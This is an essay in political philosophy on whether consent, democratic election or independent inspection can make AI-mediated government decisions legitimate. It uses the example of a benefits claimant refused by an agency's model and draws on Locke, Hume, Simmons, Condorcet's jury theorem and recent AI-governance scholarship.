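# Consent, Election and Inspection as Sources of Political Legitimacy in AI-Mediated Government

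## Legitimacy, authority and AI-mediated decisions

Political legitimacy is the moral standing that power has when the right people hold it and use it rightly. Philosophers have mostly studied the legitimacy of the state, asking why a parliament may tax people who voted against the tax, or why a court may jail a man who disputes the verdict. The same question now arises wherever a computer system helps make the decision. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), a philosophical account of power and artificial intelligence, lists criminal justice, tax auditing, social services, immigration and defence among the government services that now depend on machine learning and related technologies. Machine learning is software that derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

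An AI-mediated decision is an official or rule-like decision that an AI system advises on, makes, or sets the standard for. The decision subject is the person it applies to. The term "rule-like" extends the definition to private companies. When a chatbot refuses a request because of its developer's terms of service, the developer may call the refusal a safety measure. Lazar agrees that it partly is, but says the company is also using the model to govern its users.

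### A refused claim

Suppose a national benefits agency uses a model to decide 100,000 claims a year. Parliament passed the act that sets out who qualifies, a minister runs the agency, and a private contractor trained the model on old case files. One claimant is refused and asks by what right the decision binds her.

She might hear in reply that she and others chose this government, or that independent people checked the system and it is accurate.

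The first reply appeals to authorisation, a collective grant of authority that is normally made by equal votes and binds even those who voted against it. Its individual counterpart is consent, a person's informed and voluntary agreement to be subject to an authority. The second reply appeals to demonstrated inspection, in which someone other than the operator checks the system's actual outputs against a stated standard and others can verify the results. The inspection view holds that such inspection can by itself give the operator authority to decide. Often an official could give both replies, since an elected government can order an inspection. Only one reply is available when a system has passed every test but nobody with a mandate approved it, or when parliament approved a system that nobody tested.

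### Power and the right to it

Power is the ability to make decisions that affect others who cannot do the same in return. This definition is based on Lazar's description of power, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. The agency can stop the claimant's income, and she has no comparable control over it.

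For Lazar, the amount of power at stake depends on its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one holder can affect). Using a model instead of caseworkers may leave degree and scope roughly unchanged, since a refusal has much the same effect either way, but it increases concentration. If a hundred caseworkers share the 100,000 claims equally, a harsh one harms at most a thousand people, whereas whoever sets the model's cut-off affects all the claimants. Lazar gives the real example of COMPAS, software that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States. The chief executive of Northpointe, which owns it, could shift decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to use one understanding of fairness rather than another. Previously, nobody could do that except through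 the legislatures and the courts.

It is less clear whether the model itself holds power. Lazar treats a program that carries out pre-set rules as a tool, so the people who installed it hold the power. But he thinks a system that learned its own rule and runs beyond anyone's effective control may hold power itself. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) attributes power only to people and firms, including the officials who use a system and those who design and deploy it. On this account, a single system can involve several power-holders, and each needs a justification. The contractor, as well as the agency, may therefore owe the claimant a justification.

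One objection is that the agency had the right to refuse claims before it bought the model, so a change of tools should not reopen the question of legitimacy. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued similarly that AI brings no new demand for legitimation, because it enters systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new relation arises, and needs its own grounds for legitimacy, if the parties change or if the kind of power one has over the other changes, regardless of coercion. They accept that a power the law has already legitimated needs no second grant. That seems right, though people can still disagree about which cases involve a new relation. Software that adds up a claimant's income probably creates no new relation, whereas a contractor that chose how much doubt counts against her is a new party with a new power.

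Authority is the right to exercise power over others, and people usually think it gives those others some duty to comply. A mugger has power but no authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates three things philosophers have meant by a state's authority. The weakest is that the state is justified in issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey. A stronger notion is the power to create duties by issuing directives, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit. The strongest is a right to rule, which adds that subjects owe it to the state to do their part.

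Most theorists hold that the duty to obey does not depend on the content of the directive. Drivers should keep to 55 miles an hour because the legislature set that limit, even if 60 would have been better. Every serious theory limits this duty. Authority is still a demanding thing for an agency to assert, because within those limits a decision that is somewhat wrong binds the claimant, at least until somebody overturns it.

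The encyclopedia also distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, gives a patient reason to believe she is ill. An accurate model at first seems more like the doctor than like a legislature. When it finds a claimant ineligible, the model's record of accuracy gives her reason to believe that she probably does not qualify, but a further argument is needed to show that she has a duty to accept the refusal. The best-known attempt at such an argument is Joseph Raz's theory that authority is justified if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

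### Standing and belief

"Legitimacy" also has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. Many social scientists use the word for perceived legitimacy, the belief of the governed that power over them is rightful, even if they are mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Max Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief that lends prestige to those in charge, and he traced that belief to tradition, the charisma of rulers or trust in legality. The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's account leaves out what people think would justify power. For Beetham, a power relationship is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", rather than when people believe it is legitimate.

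Suppose an agency uses a model to decide claims, and claimants accept its refusals because they think an outside auditor tested the model, though none did. The agency is legitimate by Weber's measure for as long as they believe this, but not by Beetham's, because it fails the claimants' own standard. Someone assessing the agency's moral standing would also ask whether an audit would have been enough.

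Perceived legitimacy still matters a great deal in practice. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy*, says the function of legitimacy is to secure voluntary compliance with unwelcome decisions, which governments need because they cannot inspect every claimant. But people's belief that an institution is legitimate is weak evidence of its moral standing, and Stone and Mittelstadt give reasons to think this evidence is even weaker for automated systems. People stop questioning what they deal with every day, computed results look objective, and firms keep their systems secret. They also point out that Enron and Volkswagen were respected companies until their misconduct became public.

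Recent writing on AI uses "legitimacy" in both senses. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats it as public recognition, which depends on whether governance appears reasoned, authored and answerable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades governance arrangements against a moral standard. Its top mark requires democratic authorisation and public reasoning, and an arrangement fails if private actors wield government-like authority without accountability to the people affected. A popular private system could therefore do well on the first measure and fail the second.

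### Who, how and for what

Lazar argues that power is justified only if it serves justified ends, is exercised in the right way, and is held by people with a right to it. Stone and Mittelstadt turn these conditions into three questions. The "what" question is about the goals power serves. The "how" question is whether decisions follow known rules, treat like cases alike, come with reasons, and can be challenged. The "who" question is why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail conditions.

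In the benefits agency example, who decides, how they decide and what they aim to achieve can each fail separately. A university team might build a more accurate model than the agency's, follow an impeccable procedure, and want the money to reach exactly the people parliament intended. If the team then sent its own refusals to claimants, nobody would have to obey them, because the team has no authority to decide claims. If the agency kept its statutory authority but its model treated identical claims differently depending on the day they arrived, the procedure would be at fault. An agency with a sound mandate and procedure could also run the scheme to harvest medical records for its contractor to sell, and the fault would then lie in its purpose.

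Stone and Mittelstadt argue the point with an example from private life. You may be a better investor than your friend, care about her, and be certain to manage her money well, but none of this entitles you to manage it. The example is persuasive but proves a little less than they need, because the friend is the natural person to decide what happens to her own money. With a claim on public funds, there is no natural decider and somebody other than the claimant has to rule, so competence looks more relevant to choosing who decides. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, hold that the right to rule comes from ruling well. Lazar allows that good ends and good procedure may give a person a strong claim to authority, but holds that the political community must still license its use.

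A good reason to let a regime enforce a law can sometimes outweigh the regime's illegitimacy without making it legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where preventing murder was reason enough to let the state enforce its law against murder, though the regime remained illegitimate. Legitimacy also does not require the best possible result. John Rawls, for one, thought that institutions could be legitimate and still unjust.

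Authors use "legitimacy" and "authority" differently. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the standard of how power is exercised and "authority" for the standard of who exercises it, while Stone and Mittelstadt reserve "legitimacy" for the "who" standard. It is clearest to use "authority" for the right to decide and "legitimacy" for the broader condition in which those with power both hold and exercise it rightly.

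Political scientists classify legitimacy differently, using terms from systems theory. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrases. Government by the people gives input legitimacy, where decisions bind because they come from the preferences of the governed. Government for the people gives output legitimacy, where decisions bind because they serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone. Scharpf means both as arguments for a moral duty to obey. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness of the process between input and output. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for limited participation, or the reverse, but *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*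 (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) argues that a good process makes up for neither bad results nor missing participation, while a corrupt one casts doubt on both. The claimant's first reply is an input argument. The second is an output argument that also relies partly on throughput, because inspection is a process whose value to her depends on who carried it out and how.

### What the system does

Much also depends on whether the system advises an official who then decides, decides under a rule that people wrote, or sets the rule itself. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) treats using AI to generate rules separately from using it to apply them. Adding a distinction between advising and deciding gives these three roles.

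At the agency, an advisory model gives each claim a score and a caseworker signs the letter. A deciding model applies the act's income limit and sends the letter itself. A model can also set rules, which is easier to miss. Parliament may have written that benefits go to people "unable to work" without defining the phrase. If the model learned from old files which combinations of age, illness and job history count as inability, it has in effect set the legal standard, even if its formal role is advisory and a caseworker still signs the letter.

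A system that sets rules also brings values that its user may not have chosen. Engel reports that he and his colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem (may one sacrifice one person to save five?). In the version where a bystander pulls a lever, all four intervened more often than the human participants did. In the other two versions, Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three models were quite willing. Telling the models which moral theory to follow changed Gemini's answers a good deal and Llama's hardly at all. Trolley problems are very different from benefits law, and findings about particular models go out of date quickly. But the result suggests that two agencies applying the same statute could end up with different rules if their models came from different suppliers.

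### Where the inspection view comes from

The inspection view is a reconstruction from several authors who wrote for other purposes, and no school holds it as a doctrine. Stone and Mittelstadt collect a number of its parts. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue that limits on predictive accuracy can undermine the legitimacy of automated decisions. Ari Waldman makes fairness a key requirement. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that agencies hold delegated power because of their expertise and efficiency, and that automation erodes both. Most of these are criticisms that bad outputs undermine legitimacy. The inspection view needs the further claim that good outputs confer legitimacy, which a critic need not accept. Angelina Wang and her colleagues, for example, count accuracy, efficiency and fairness as necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient.

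The positive half comes from Arneson's claim that good results justify rule and from the output side of Scharpf's scheme. Both fit only loosely. Scharpf's output legitimacy includes courts, individual rights and the accountability of office holders to voters, so a government could not earn it by test scores alone. Producing good results is also different from demonstrating them. Lazar argues that members of the political community must be able to establish that power over them is rightly held and used, so even someone who denies that inspection gives anybody the right to decide has a reason to want it.

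## What individual consent can authorise

Nobody asked the refused claimant whether she agreed to have a model decide her case. According to a long tradition in political philosophy, this matters more than the model's accuracy, because nobody can acquire a right to command her unless she grants it. The tradition's classic text is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, from late seventeenth-century England. The tradition's best-known modern critic, A. John Simmons, accepts in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that consent would bind people if they gave it, but thinks very few ever have.

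### The argument

The argument starts from the premise that people are naturally free. Simmons takes this to mean that everyone has a right to act as she chooses, without coercion, within moral limits that apply to everybody. A naturally free person still may not murder her neighbour, but she is not born with a duty to obey any particular government.

The other premise is that she can lose this freedom only through her own agreement. Locke denies that a father can bind his son, so a contract among the founders of a state cannot bind people born into it later. The agreement must also be deliberate. Someone who says the words of a promise without realising what they mean has not promised anything, and consent theorists think the same is true of agreeing to a government's authority. If both premises hold, a government has no authority over anyone who has not agreed to it.

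Simmons points out that, under consent theory, even a person born into a perfect state remains free not to join it, because nobody else may decide what is in her interest. An agency whose model never made a mistake would therefore have no more right to the claimant's compliance than a careless one, whereas the inspection view implies that it would have more.

Hardly anyone denies that informed adults should keep to arrangements they have freely accepted. The dispute is over whether only such acceptance can create a duty to obey. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that people could not live securely without government, and that this necessity explains the duty to obey without any contract. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, objects to theories that base obedience on a general duty of this sort. If people must support just institutions because justice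 is valuable, just Swedish institutions merit an American's support as much as just American ones do, and nothing ties her to her own state in particular. Similarly, if accuracy alone created a duty to comply, the claimant would have to obey the university team's refusals too. The objection works well against accuracy as the sole ground of authority, but less well against the idea that people need some common decision-maker and should obey whichever one is in place.

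Taken strictly, the argument also gives every citizen a veto. Locke conceded that unanimous consent is "next to impossible ever to be had", because illness and business keep people away from assemblies and people's interests conflict. His solution was for each person to agree once to join the community and for the majority to decide from then on, so collective authorisation depends on an earlier individual agreement. Simmons mentions that a government could instead be legitimate towards the citizens who agreed to it and illegitimate towards the rest, an option that, as far as he knows, the classic authors never tried.

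### What counts as agreeing

A person who consents, in Simmons's strict sense, gives someone else a right to act where normally only she may act, and takes on a duty not to interfere. She can therefore consent only to the use of what is hers. The claimant can let a contractor read her medical records, but she cannot consent for the other 99,999 people whose claims go through the same model that year.

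Express consent, in words or by signature, is the clearest kind. It can justify a later decision against the person who gave it, if the decision stays within the terms she accepted. But most citizens have never given it to their government, and Simmons adds that occasions for swearing allegiance usually involve some threat of coercion.

Tacit consent is consent by silence. Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed to come on Tuesday. Silence counts as consent only if the board members know that their agreement is being sought, how to object, and by when. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not seriously harm the objector. If the chairman accepted objections only in the form of a perfect back handspring, or jailed anyone who objected,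 the board's silence would not be consent.

Locke was much less strict about what counts as consent. He thought a man consents tacitly by owning land, taking lodgings for a week or travelling on the highway, whatever he intends. Such a man must obey the laws while he stays, though he does not become a member of the society. Simmons replies that travelling on a road does not express agreement to anything, and that any duty created by enjoying public benefits comes from fairness or gratitude rather than consent. He also argues that voting cannot be the source of the duty to obey the law, because people assume they have that duty whether or not they vote.

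Some philosophers still defend tacit consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats it as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can overturn. A claimant could presumably overturn it by showing that she had never heard of the model. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This makes consent easier to find, but people rarely dissent from a system they do not know exists.

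### Consent that nobody gave

Other theories do not require actual agreement. One appeals to what a person would have agreed to if asked. Simmons finds this implausible. A man who would have bought a property last year, had he known it was for sale, does not owe the price now. If a survey found that most claimants would have accepted the model, the agency would have a good reason to ask for their consent but would not yet have it.

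Another version of hypothetical consent appeals to what a perfectly rational person would agree to. Simmons notes that the duty then comes from the qualities of the institution, regardless of the actual person's dealings with it. This version is therefore close to the inspection view. If an ideal claimant would accept the model because it is accurate, then the accuracy justifies the decision and her hypothetical agreement adds little. John Rawls's appeal to principles that no reasonable person would reject is similar, and has the further problem that reasonable people disagree about what makes a decision good.

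David Estlund proposed a more unusual kind, called normative consent, which Frank explains and then attacks in *Against Normative Consent*. Most people think duress or ignorance can make consent void, and Estlund asks why a refusal cannot be void too. Suppose someone urgently needs your car to get medical help and you have a duty to agree. Estlund holds that if you refuse, the moral situation is the same as if you had said yes. He uses this idea to explain why citizens must obey a democratic state they never agreed to join.

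Frank replies that if people already have a duty to obey the law, requiring them to consent adds nothing, just as promising not to kill someone for pleasure adds nothing to the duty not to kill them. If their duty is less specific, he argues, they can choose how to fulfil it. Someone who has agreed to lend his neighbours one garden tool a month must lend one but can choose which, so no neighbour can insist on the hedge trimmer. Similarly, a vague duty to consent cannot require people to obey one particular authority.

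Estlund could answer that sometimes only one arrangement would fulfil the duty, and he argues that trial by jury is the only system of justice acceptable from every reasonable point of view. This is much harder to argue for a benefits model. The claimant may well have a duty to accept some fair way of distributing public money, but a caseworker or another supplier's model could also distribute it fairly. Her refusal of this particular model is therefore not obviously wrong, and Estlund's theory gives no reason to treat it as void.

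### The sleeping passenger

Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that people do not consent to a government merely by staying in its territory. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages cannot freely choose to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and who therefore does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard.

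The passenger's silence fails Simmons's test because dissent would kill him. Hume also thought that people consent tacitly only if they believe the matter depends on their choice, which people born under a government usually do not. His best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. He called consent "surely the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it had almost never existed. The captain may still have authority. Somebody has to steer, and the passenger probably ought to follow orders in a storm, but his staying on board cannot be the reason.

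A claimant knowingly applies for a benefit and may have signed a form that mentions automated processing. But only one agency pays the benefit, and if she rejects the model she loses the money she needs for rent. Her staying in the system is therefore no better evidence of consent than staying aboard was for Hume's passenger, who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. If the form did not mention the model, she has not even appeared to agree to it.

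An official might reply that the agency is not threatening the claimant, only offering her money on terms she can decline. People with no good alternatives do sometimes give valid consent, as when a patient agrees to the only operation that could save her life. But the surgeon did not cause the patient's lack of options, whereas the agency closed the human route when it adopted the model. And if the claimant meets the conditions in the act, the agency already owes her the money and is adding a further condition.

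### Informed and voluntary

Stone and Mittelstadt apply two conditions to automated decisions. Consent must be informed, meaning the person knows enough to reach a considered decision, and voluntary, meaning she has reasonable alternatives.

Many systems fail the first condition because firms keep them secret and people cannot tell when one is in use. Even a model that everyone knows about may be hard to understand, since it can have millions of interdependent features. Explanation methods either simplify the whole model or explain a single output, and it is unclear how much either helps a non-expert. Stone and Mittelstadt add that a person arguably needs to know about the training data, how the organisation uses the model, and what all this means for her likely result. They think that better disclosure could solve the secrecy problem, but that some people will never understand the models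 well enough to give meaningful consent.

The worry about understanding the model seems overstated, since patients consent to anaesthetics without being able to describe the chemistry. The claimant probably needs to know how often the model wrongly refuses people like her, and what happens if she withholds consent, more than how it works. An agency could print both facts on one page if someone had measured the error rate.

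The voluntariness problem is harder to solve. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways in which people end up subject to automated decisions without a real choice. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk assessment tool on a defendant. Every provider in a sector may use such systems. Or people may have an alternative they cannot realistically reach, such as a public school that admits pupils without an algorithm but is too far away.

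Distance and cost matter most to people who are poor or socially marginalised, because they have fewer alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that if legitimacy depends on consent, these people are more likely to be subject to illegitimate systems. Two people could sign the same form for the same model, and only the one who could have gone elsewhere would have given valid consent. This seems to identify correctly who is being wronged, as a defender of consent might argue, but it leaves the agency with no way to justify its decisions to the people who depend on it most.

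Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent can, at best, legitimate systems where little is at stake. In such cases, going without the service is itself a reasonable alternative. A library could rely on consent for algorithmic book recommendations, because a reader who declines them can still browse the shelves.

### Opting out to a human

A defender of consent could best reply that the agency could let any claimant choose a caseworker instead of the model. Claimants would then have an alternative even though only one agency pays the benefit. A law could also require every provider in a sector to keep offering a human option. If the agency's letter explained the model, how to object and the deadline, silence could count as tacit consent. Asking people to opt in would be better still, because it would produce express consent.

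Whether this makes the choice voluntary depends on what opting out costs the claimant. A fee, or a day's wages lost to attending an interview, would deter poor claimants first and so recreate the inequality the opt-out should remove. The agency can prevent this fairly easily by making opting out free and possible by telephone.

Delay is harder to fix. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and keeps five caseworkers after it adopts the model, each of whom can decide 1,000 claims a year. If 10% of claimants opt out, the caseworkers will receive 10,000 claims and decide 5,000, so the backlog will grow by 5,000 every year. The human route stays quick only if few people use it or the agency hires more staff. A claimant with savings might be able to wait six months for a caseworker, but one who is behind on her rent cannot. The agency could make payments while people wait, though some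 of that money would go to people who turn out not to qualify.

Opting out may also carry a stigma. If people with weak claims expect the model to catch them, they may opt out more often than others, and officials may start to see opting out as a sign of dishonesty. Honest claimants would then have a reason to stay with the model even if they distrust it. One remedy would be to send caseworkers a random sample of ordinary claims as well, without telling them which claimants asked for a human, but this would require still more caseworkers.

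The caseworker must also offer a real alternative to the model. If he sees the model's score before deciding, or uses a definition of "unable to work" that the model derived from old files, opting out changes very little for the claimant. Even if opting out is free, quick and discreet, she remains subject to the agency, because she chooses only how it will decide. Her agreement could justify the contractor's new role in her case, but the agency's power to decide claims must come from another source, such as an act of parliament.

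### Refusing and withdrawing

Where people do have a real choice, consent lets each of them refuse individually and for any reason. A claimant does not have to prove that the model made a mistake or persuade a majority to vote against its use. She may accept that the model is more accurate than a caseworker and still not want a machine to judge whether she can work. This is valuable when people disagree about what a good decision is, because she can act on her own values without having to convince anyone else first.

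A claimant who has agreed to let a model decide her claims can withdraw her consent. Locke held that a man bound by tacit consent is free once he gives up his land and leaves, but that express consent makes him a subject permanently. Permanent consent would be a poor rule for software, because a contractor may retrain the model after the claimant accepts it, and she agreed only to the version she knew about. If she withdraws, the agency must decide her next claim some other way, but it will go on using the model for everyone who has not opted out.

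## Election and the delegation of authority to machines

Parliament passed the act under which the agency refused the claim. The claimant may well have voted against the party that proposed it, but the act still binds her. A person can stay outside an arrangement by withholding consent, but must obey the laws of an elected government even after voting for the losing side or not voting at all. Locke would explain this by a one-time agreement to accept majority decisions. If hardly anyone ever made that agreement, as Simmons argues, elections need another justification.

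Philosophers have offered two main justifications for elections. An election may be a fair way to share power among people who disagree, or it may be a good way to find the right answer. Whether a machine could replace the voters depends a great deal on which of these justifies voting.

### Equal votes

The fairness argument comes from Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff, and Stone and Mittelstadt apply it to automated decisions. People who live together have conflicting interests, so any common rule will restrict somebody. Their reasonable objection is to inequality, when some people make the rules and others only obey them. Democracy answers that objection by giving every citizen equal influence over the result. The claimant still has to obey an act she dislikes, but the people who outvoted her had one vote each, as she did.

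Stone and Mittelstadt want democratic control of automated systems because it distributes power more equally, and they accept that the public may choose badly. A clumsy benefits act can therefore bind the claimant even though the university team's better decisions cannot.

However, each of the few hundred members of parliament who passed the act had far more influence over it than she did. Stone and Mittelstadt answer with Kolodny's proposal that representatives should be beholden to the people. Voters must choose them in free elections, know which policies they intend to carry out, and be able to challenge what they do in office. On this view, a manifesto limits what the winners may do. Few manifestos are likely to mention how much doubt should count against a benefits claimant, so they limit the winners only loosely on questions like that.

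Wealth and education also give some citizens more influence than others in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt follow Viehoff in treating legitimacy as a matter of degree: some elections are too unequal to authorise anything, and others partially authorise a government. This is more realistic than demanding perfect equality, but it is hard to apply to a refusal letter, because the claimant either has to accept the decision or does not.

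### Permanent minorities

Equal votes may not be enough for people who lose every time. Suppose 60% of a town's voters speak one language, 40% speak another, and everyone votes with their own group. After fifty votes, the smaller group has won none. Its members plainly have a complaint, even though the votes met the definition of equal influence. Each of them had the same vote as everyone else, and no single voter in the larger group could have changed a result either.

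A defender of the equality argument can say that the complaint is about unfair treatment rather than voting, and that constitutional rights should deal with it. Or he can say that influence is equal only where voters are open to persuasion, so that those who lose one election have some chance of joining a later majority. The second answer seems better, because it explains why it is tolerable to lose one election but not to lose all of them. But it also means that an election can be unfair to the losers even if the ballots are counted correctly.

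People who depend on benefits have little power in elections. In a country with 40 million voters, 100,000 claimants make up 0.25% of the electorate. Automation may also create minorities that nobody knows exist. If a model refuses people with irregular work histories unusually often, those people have a common interest in changing it, but they cannot campaign together until someone discovers the pattern.

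### Majorities and correct answers

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem that gives a mathematical basis for the idea that voting finds the right answer. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

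If three voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. In general, for an odd number n of independent voters who are each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

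A majority of a large group is likely to be right even if each voter is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 58% of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 74%, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. Among 1,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 511, ten more than the 501 needed for a majority. Chance typically moves that total by about 16 in either direction, so the majority is still wrong about one time in four.

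Now suppose that all 1,001 voters ask the same AI model, which is also right 51% of the time, and vote as it recommends. All the votes then reflect one opinion, so the majority is right 51% of the time. Even if only 101 voters follow the model and the other 900 think for themselves, the majority is right only a little over 51% of the time. On average, the 900 favour the right answer by about 18 votes, which a block of 101 easily overturns.

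This fragility comes mostly from the voters' low accuracy. If the 900 were each right 60% of the time, their expected lead would be 180 votes, and the majority would be right more than 99% of the time even when the model gave its followers the wrong answer. Human voters were never fully independent either, since they share newspapers and parties. Engel points out that a voter can now ask a language model where the parties stand on an issue she cares about. This may make her better informed, but it may also make her errors more similar to other people's. Consulting different models would help somewhat, though he notes that their developers probably trained them on similar data.

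The theorem is a poor defence of voting against a very accurate machine. If the model were right 90% of the time, a public that followed it would do better than a majority of 1,001 independent voters who were each right 51% of the time. Someone who values elections only for their accuracy would then have to recommend obeying the model. Under the theorem, voting can also reduce accuracy. If each voter is right 49% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right only about 26% of the time. The theorem also applies only where there is a correct answer. Whether the claimant's employer paid her contributions has one, but whether disabled people should have more public money than pensioners may not.

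### Inferring what people want

If the purpose of an election is to discover what people want, a machine might discover it without one. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) discusses Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. Some developers have made similar promises in earnest. *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction* (Erman and Furendal, 2023), which distinguishes governing AI from governing by means of it, describes a chatbot called Politician Sam, whose makers say it can work out voters' views from social media and so deliver "true representation".

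More careful tools already exist, such as Polis, a platform where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. An algorithm uses the votes to estimate who thinks alike, and picks out statements that win support from people whose views otherwise differ. In newer systems, a language model reads what participants write in their own words, drafts several collective statements, and predicts how each participant would rate each draft. The system then uses those predictions to select a statement, so it counts some ratings that no participant gave.

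Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no collective will, independent of some procedure, for such a system to find. Suppose, for example, that 100 citizens rank three ways to spend a surplus in the benefits budget: higher payments, wider eligibility and faster decisions. Forty put payments first, speed second and eligibility last. Thirty-five put eligibility first, speed second and payments last. Twenty-five put speed first, eligibility second and payments last. If the option with the most first choices wins, the money goes to higher payments. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' second choices count instead, eligibility beats payments by 60 to 40. If the options are compared in pairs, speed beats both of the others.

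Even with complete data on everyone's rankings, somebody would still have to choose the rule for combining them, and the winner depends on that rule. A public statute sets the rule for an election, but an engineer may choose the one used in software.

Parliament could set the rule for the software too, so this objection does not defeat the proposal. But people form their views partly by arguing and by having to decide, so a model that predicts their votes from what they said last month may miss what they would conclude after a campaign. The surest test of its prediction would be an actual vote, which a country that had given up voting could no longer hold.

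Even a perfect prediction might leave out the value of taking part. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan has proposed building society's values into the algorithms that govern it, possibly by having algorithms aggregate people's preferences. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, object that this ignores the value of participation. They hold that people have a claim to be heard, and to have those in charge take their needs seriously, whether or not the decision improves as a result. Revel and Pénigaud would use the tools only to help citizens understand one another before they decide, and call binding use dangerously misguided. That restriction gives up little, because the agency could still use such a tool to learn what thousands of claimants think of its forms, and a minister would answer for what the agency did next.

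### Voting on policy that a machine wrote

A community might instead let an AI system write its policies and keep the final vote for itself. Slater (2025) defends a version of this in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*. He starts from Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected legislatures with single-issue panels of about 300 randomly chosen citizens. Guerrero expects these panels to govern better and be more responsive to public opinion. Slater replies that if those were the only criteria for choosing how a country makes laws, a good enough AI system would be a better choice than the panels.

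Slater imagines a policymaking machine, Landru, that draws on data about the whole population. Nearly everyone agrees that its policies are far better than those of the politicians, and eventually a referendum hands all policy over to it. Slater thinks something is still missing, and compares Landru to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, she would have no grievance, but she would still not have made the decision.

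Slater explains the loss in terms of autonomy. He borrows the philosopher Ben Colburn's idea that an autonomous person decides what is valuable and is responsible for how her life goes, and he extends it to whole communities. The public must therefore vote regularly, because autonomy is a feature of a life over time and a single referendum cannot secure it. The public must also understand the reasons for the policies, because people cannot be responsible for choices they know nothing about. If Landru could not explain why it favoured one policy over another, the public could not authorise its policies. Not every voter needs to follow the explanation directly, since those who understand it can explain it to the rest.

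This is a reasonable standard, and probably no stricter than what people expect of a finance bill. Slater leaves open how often the votes must come and how detailed they must be. He suggests a possible vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, which his own appeal to regular participation seems to rule out. It also matters who chooses the questions. Slater cites as a model Ireland's referendum on abortion, which was held after a citizens' assembly had worked out what to ask. If Landru drafted every bill and the public could only accept or reject it, voters could never decide on a policy that Landru had not proposed.

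Erman and Furendal allow that a parliament may delegate some of its power to an AI system, but deny that the system could replace it, because the people bound by the rules should set the community's aims together. They consider the objection that voters could authorise a machine just as they authorise members of parliament, and answer that this assumes somebody has already settled the agenda. A parliament that can amend Landru's bills and introduce its own would meet their concern.

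The equality argument alone would not have excluded Landru. If nobody controls the machine, all citizens equally lack influence over its decisions, and none rules another. Slater therefore needs the appeal to self-government as well. In practice, somebody would maintain the machine and be able to alter it, and the complaint about unequal power would then apply to that person.

### From the voters to the model

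Many governments already use AI models from suppliers that are several steps removed from any vote. A delegation chain is the series of grants of authority that links a decision back to the voters. Erman and Furendal distinguish authorised bodies, such as a parliament, to which citizens grant power directly, from mandated bodies, such as a benefits agency, which receive power from an authorised body and may pass some of it on.

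In the claimant's case, voters elected a parliament, which passed the act and keeps the minister in office. The minister runs the agency, the agency hired the contractor, and the contractor trained the model that refused her claim. Every grant of authority may be lawful, yet voters, parliament and the minister may have no idea what the agency and the contractor decided on their behalf.

German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, holds that an act of government should have both substantive and personal legitimacy. Substantive legitimacy means that the act rests on a decision of the legislature, and any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit basis in a statute. Personal legitimacy means that the official who acts came into office with the consent of a government that itself owes its position to parliament. Private bodies may use delegated public power only as an exception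 that needs explicit justification, such as their superior expertise.

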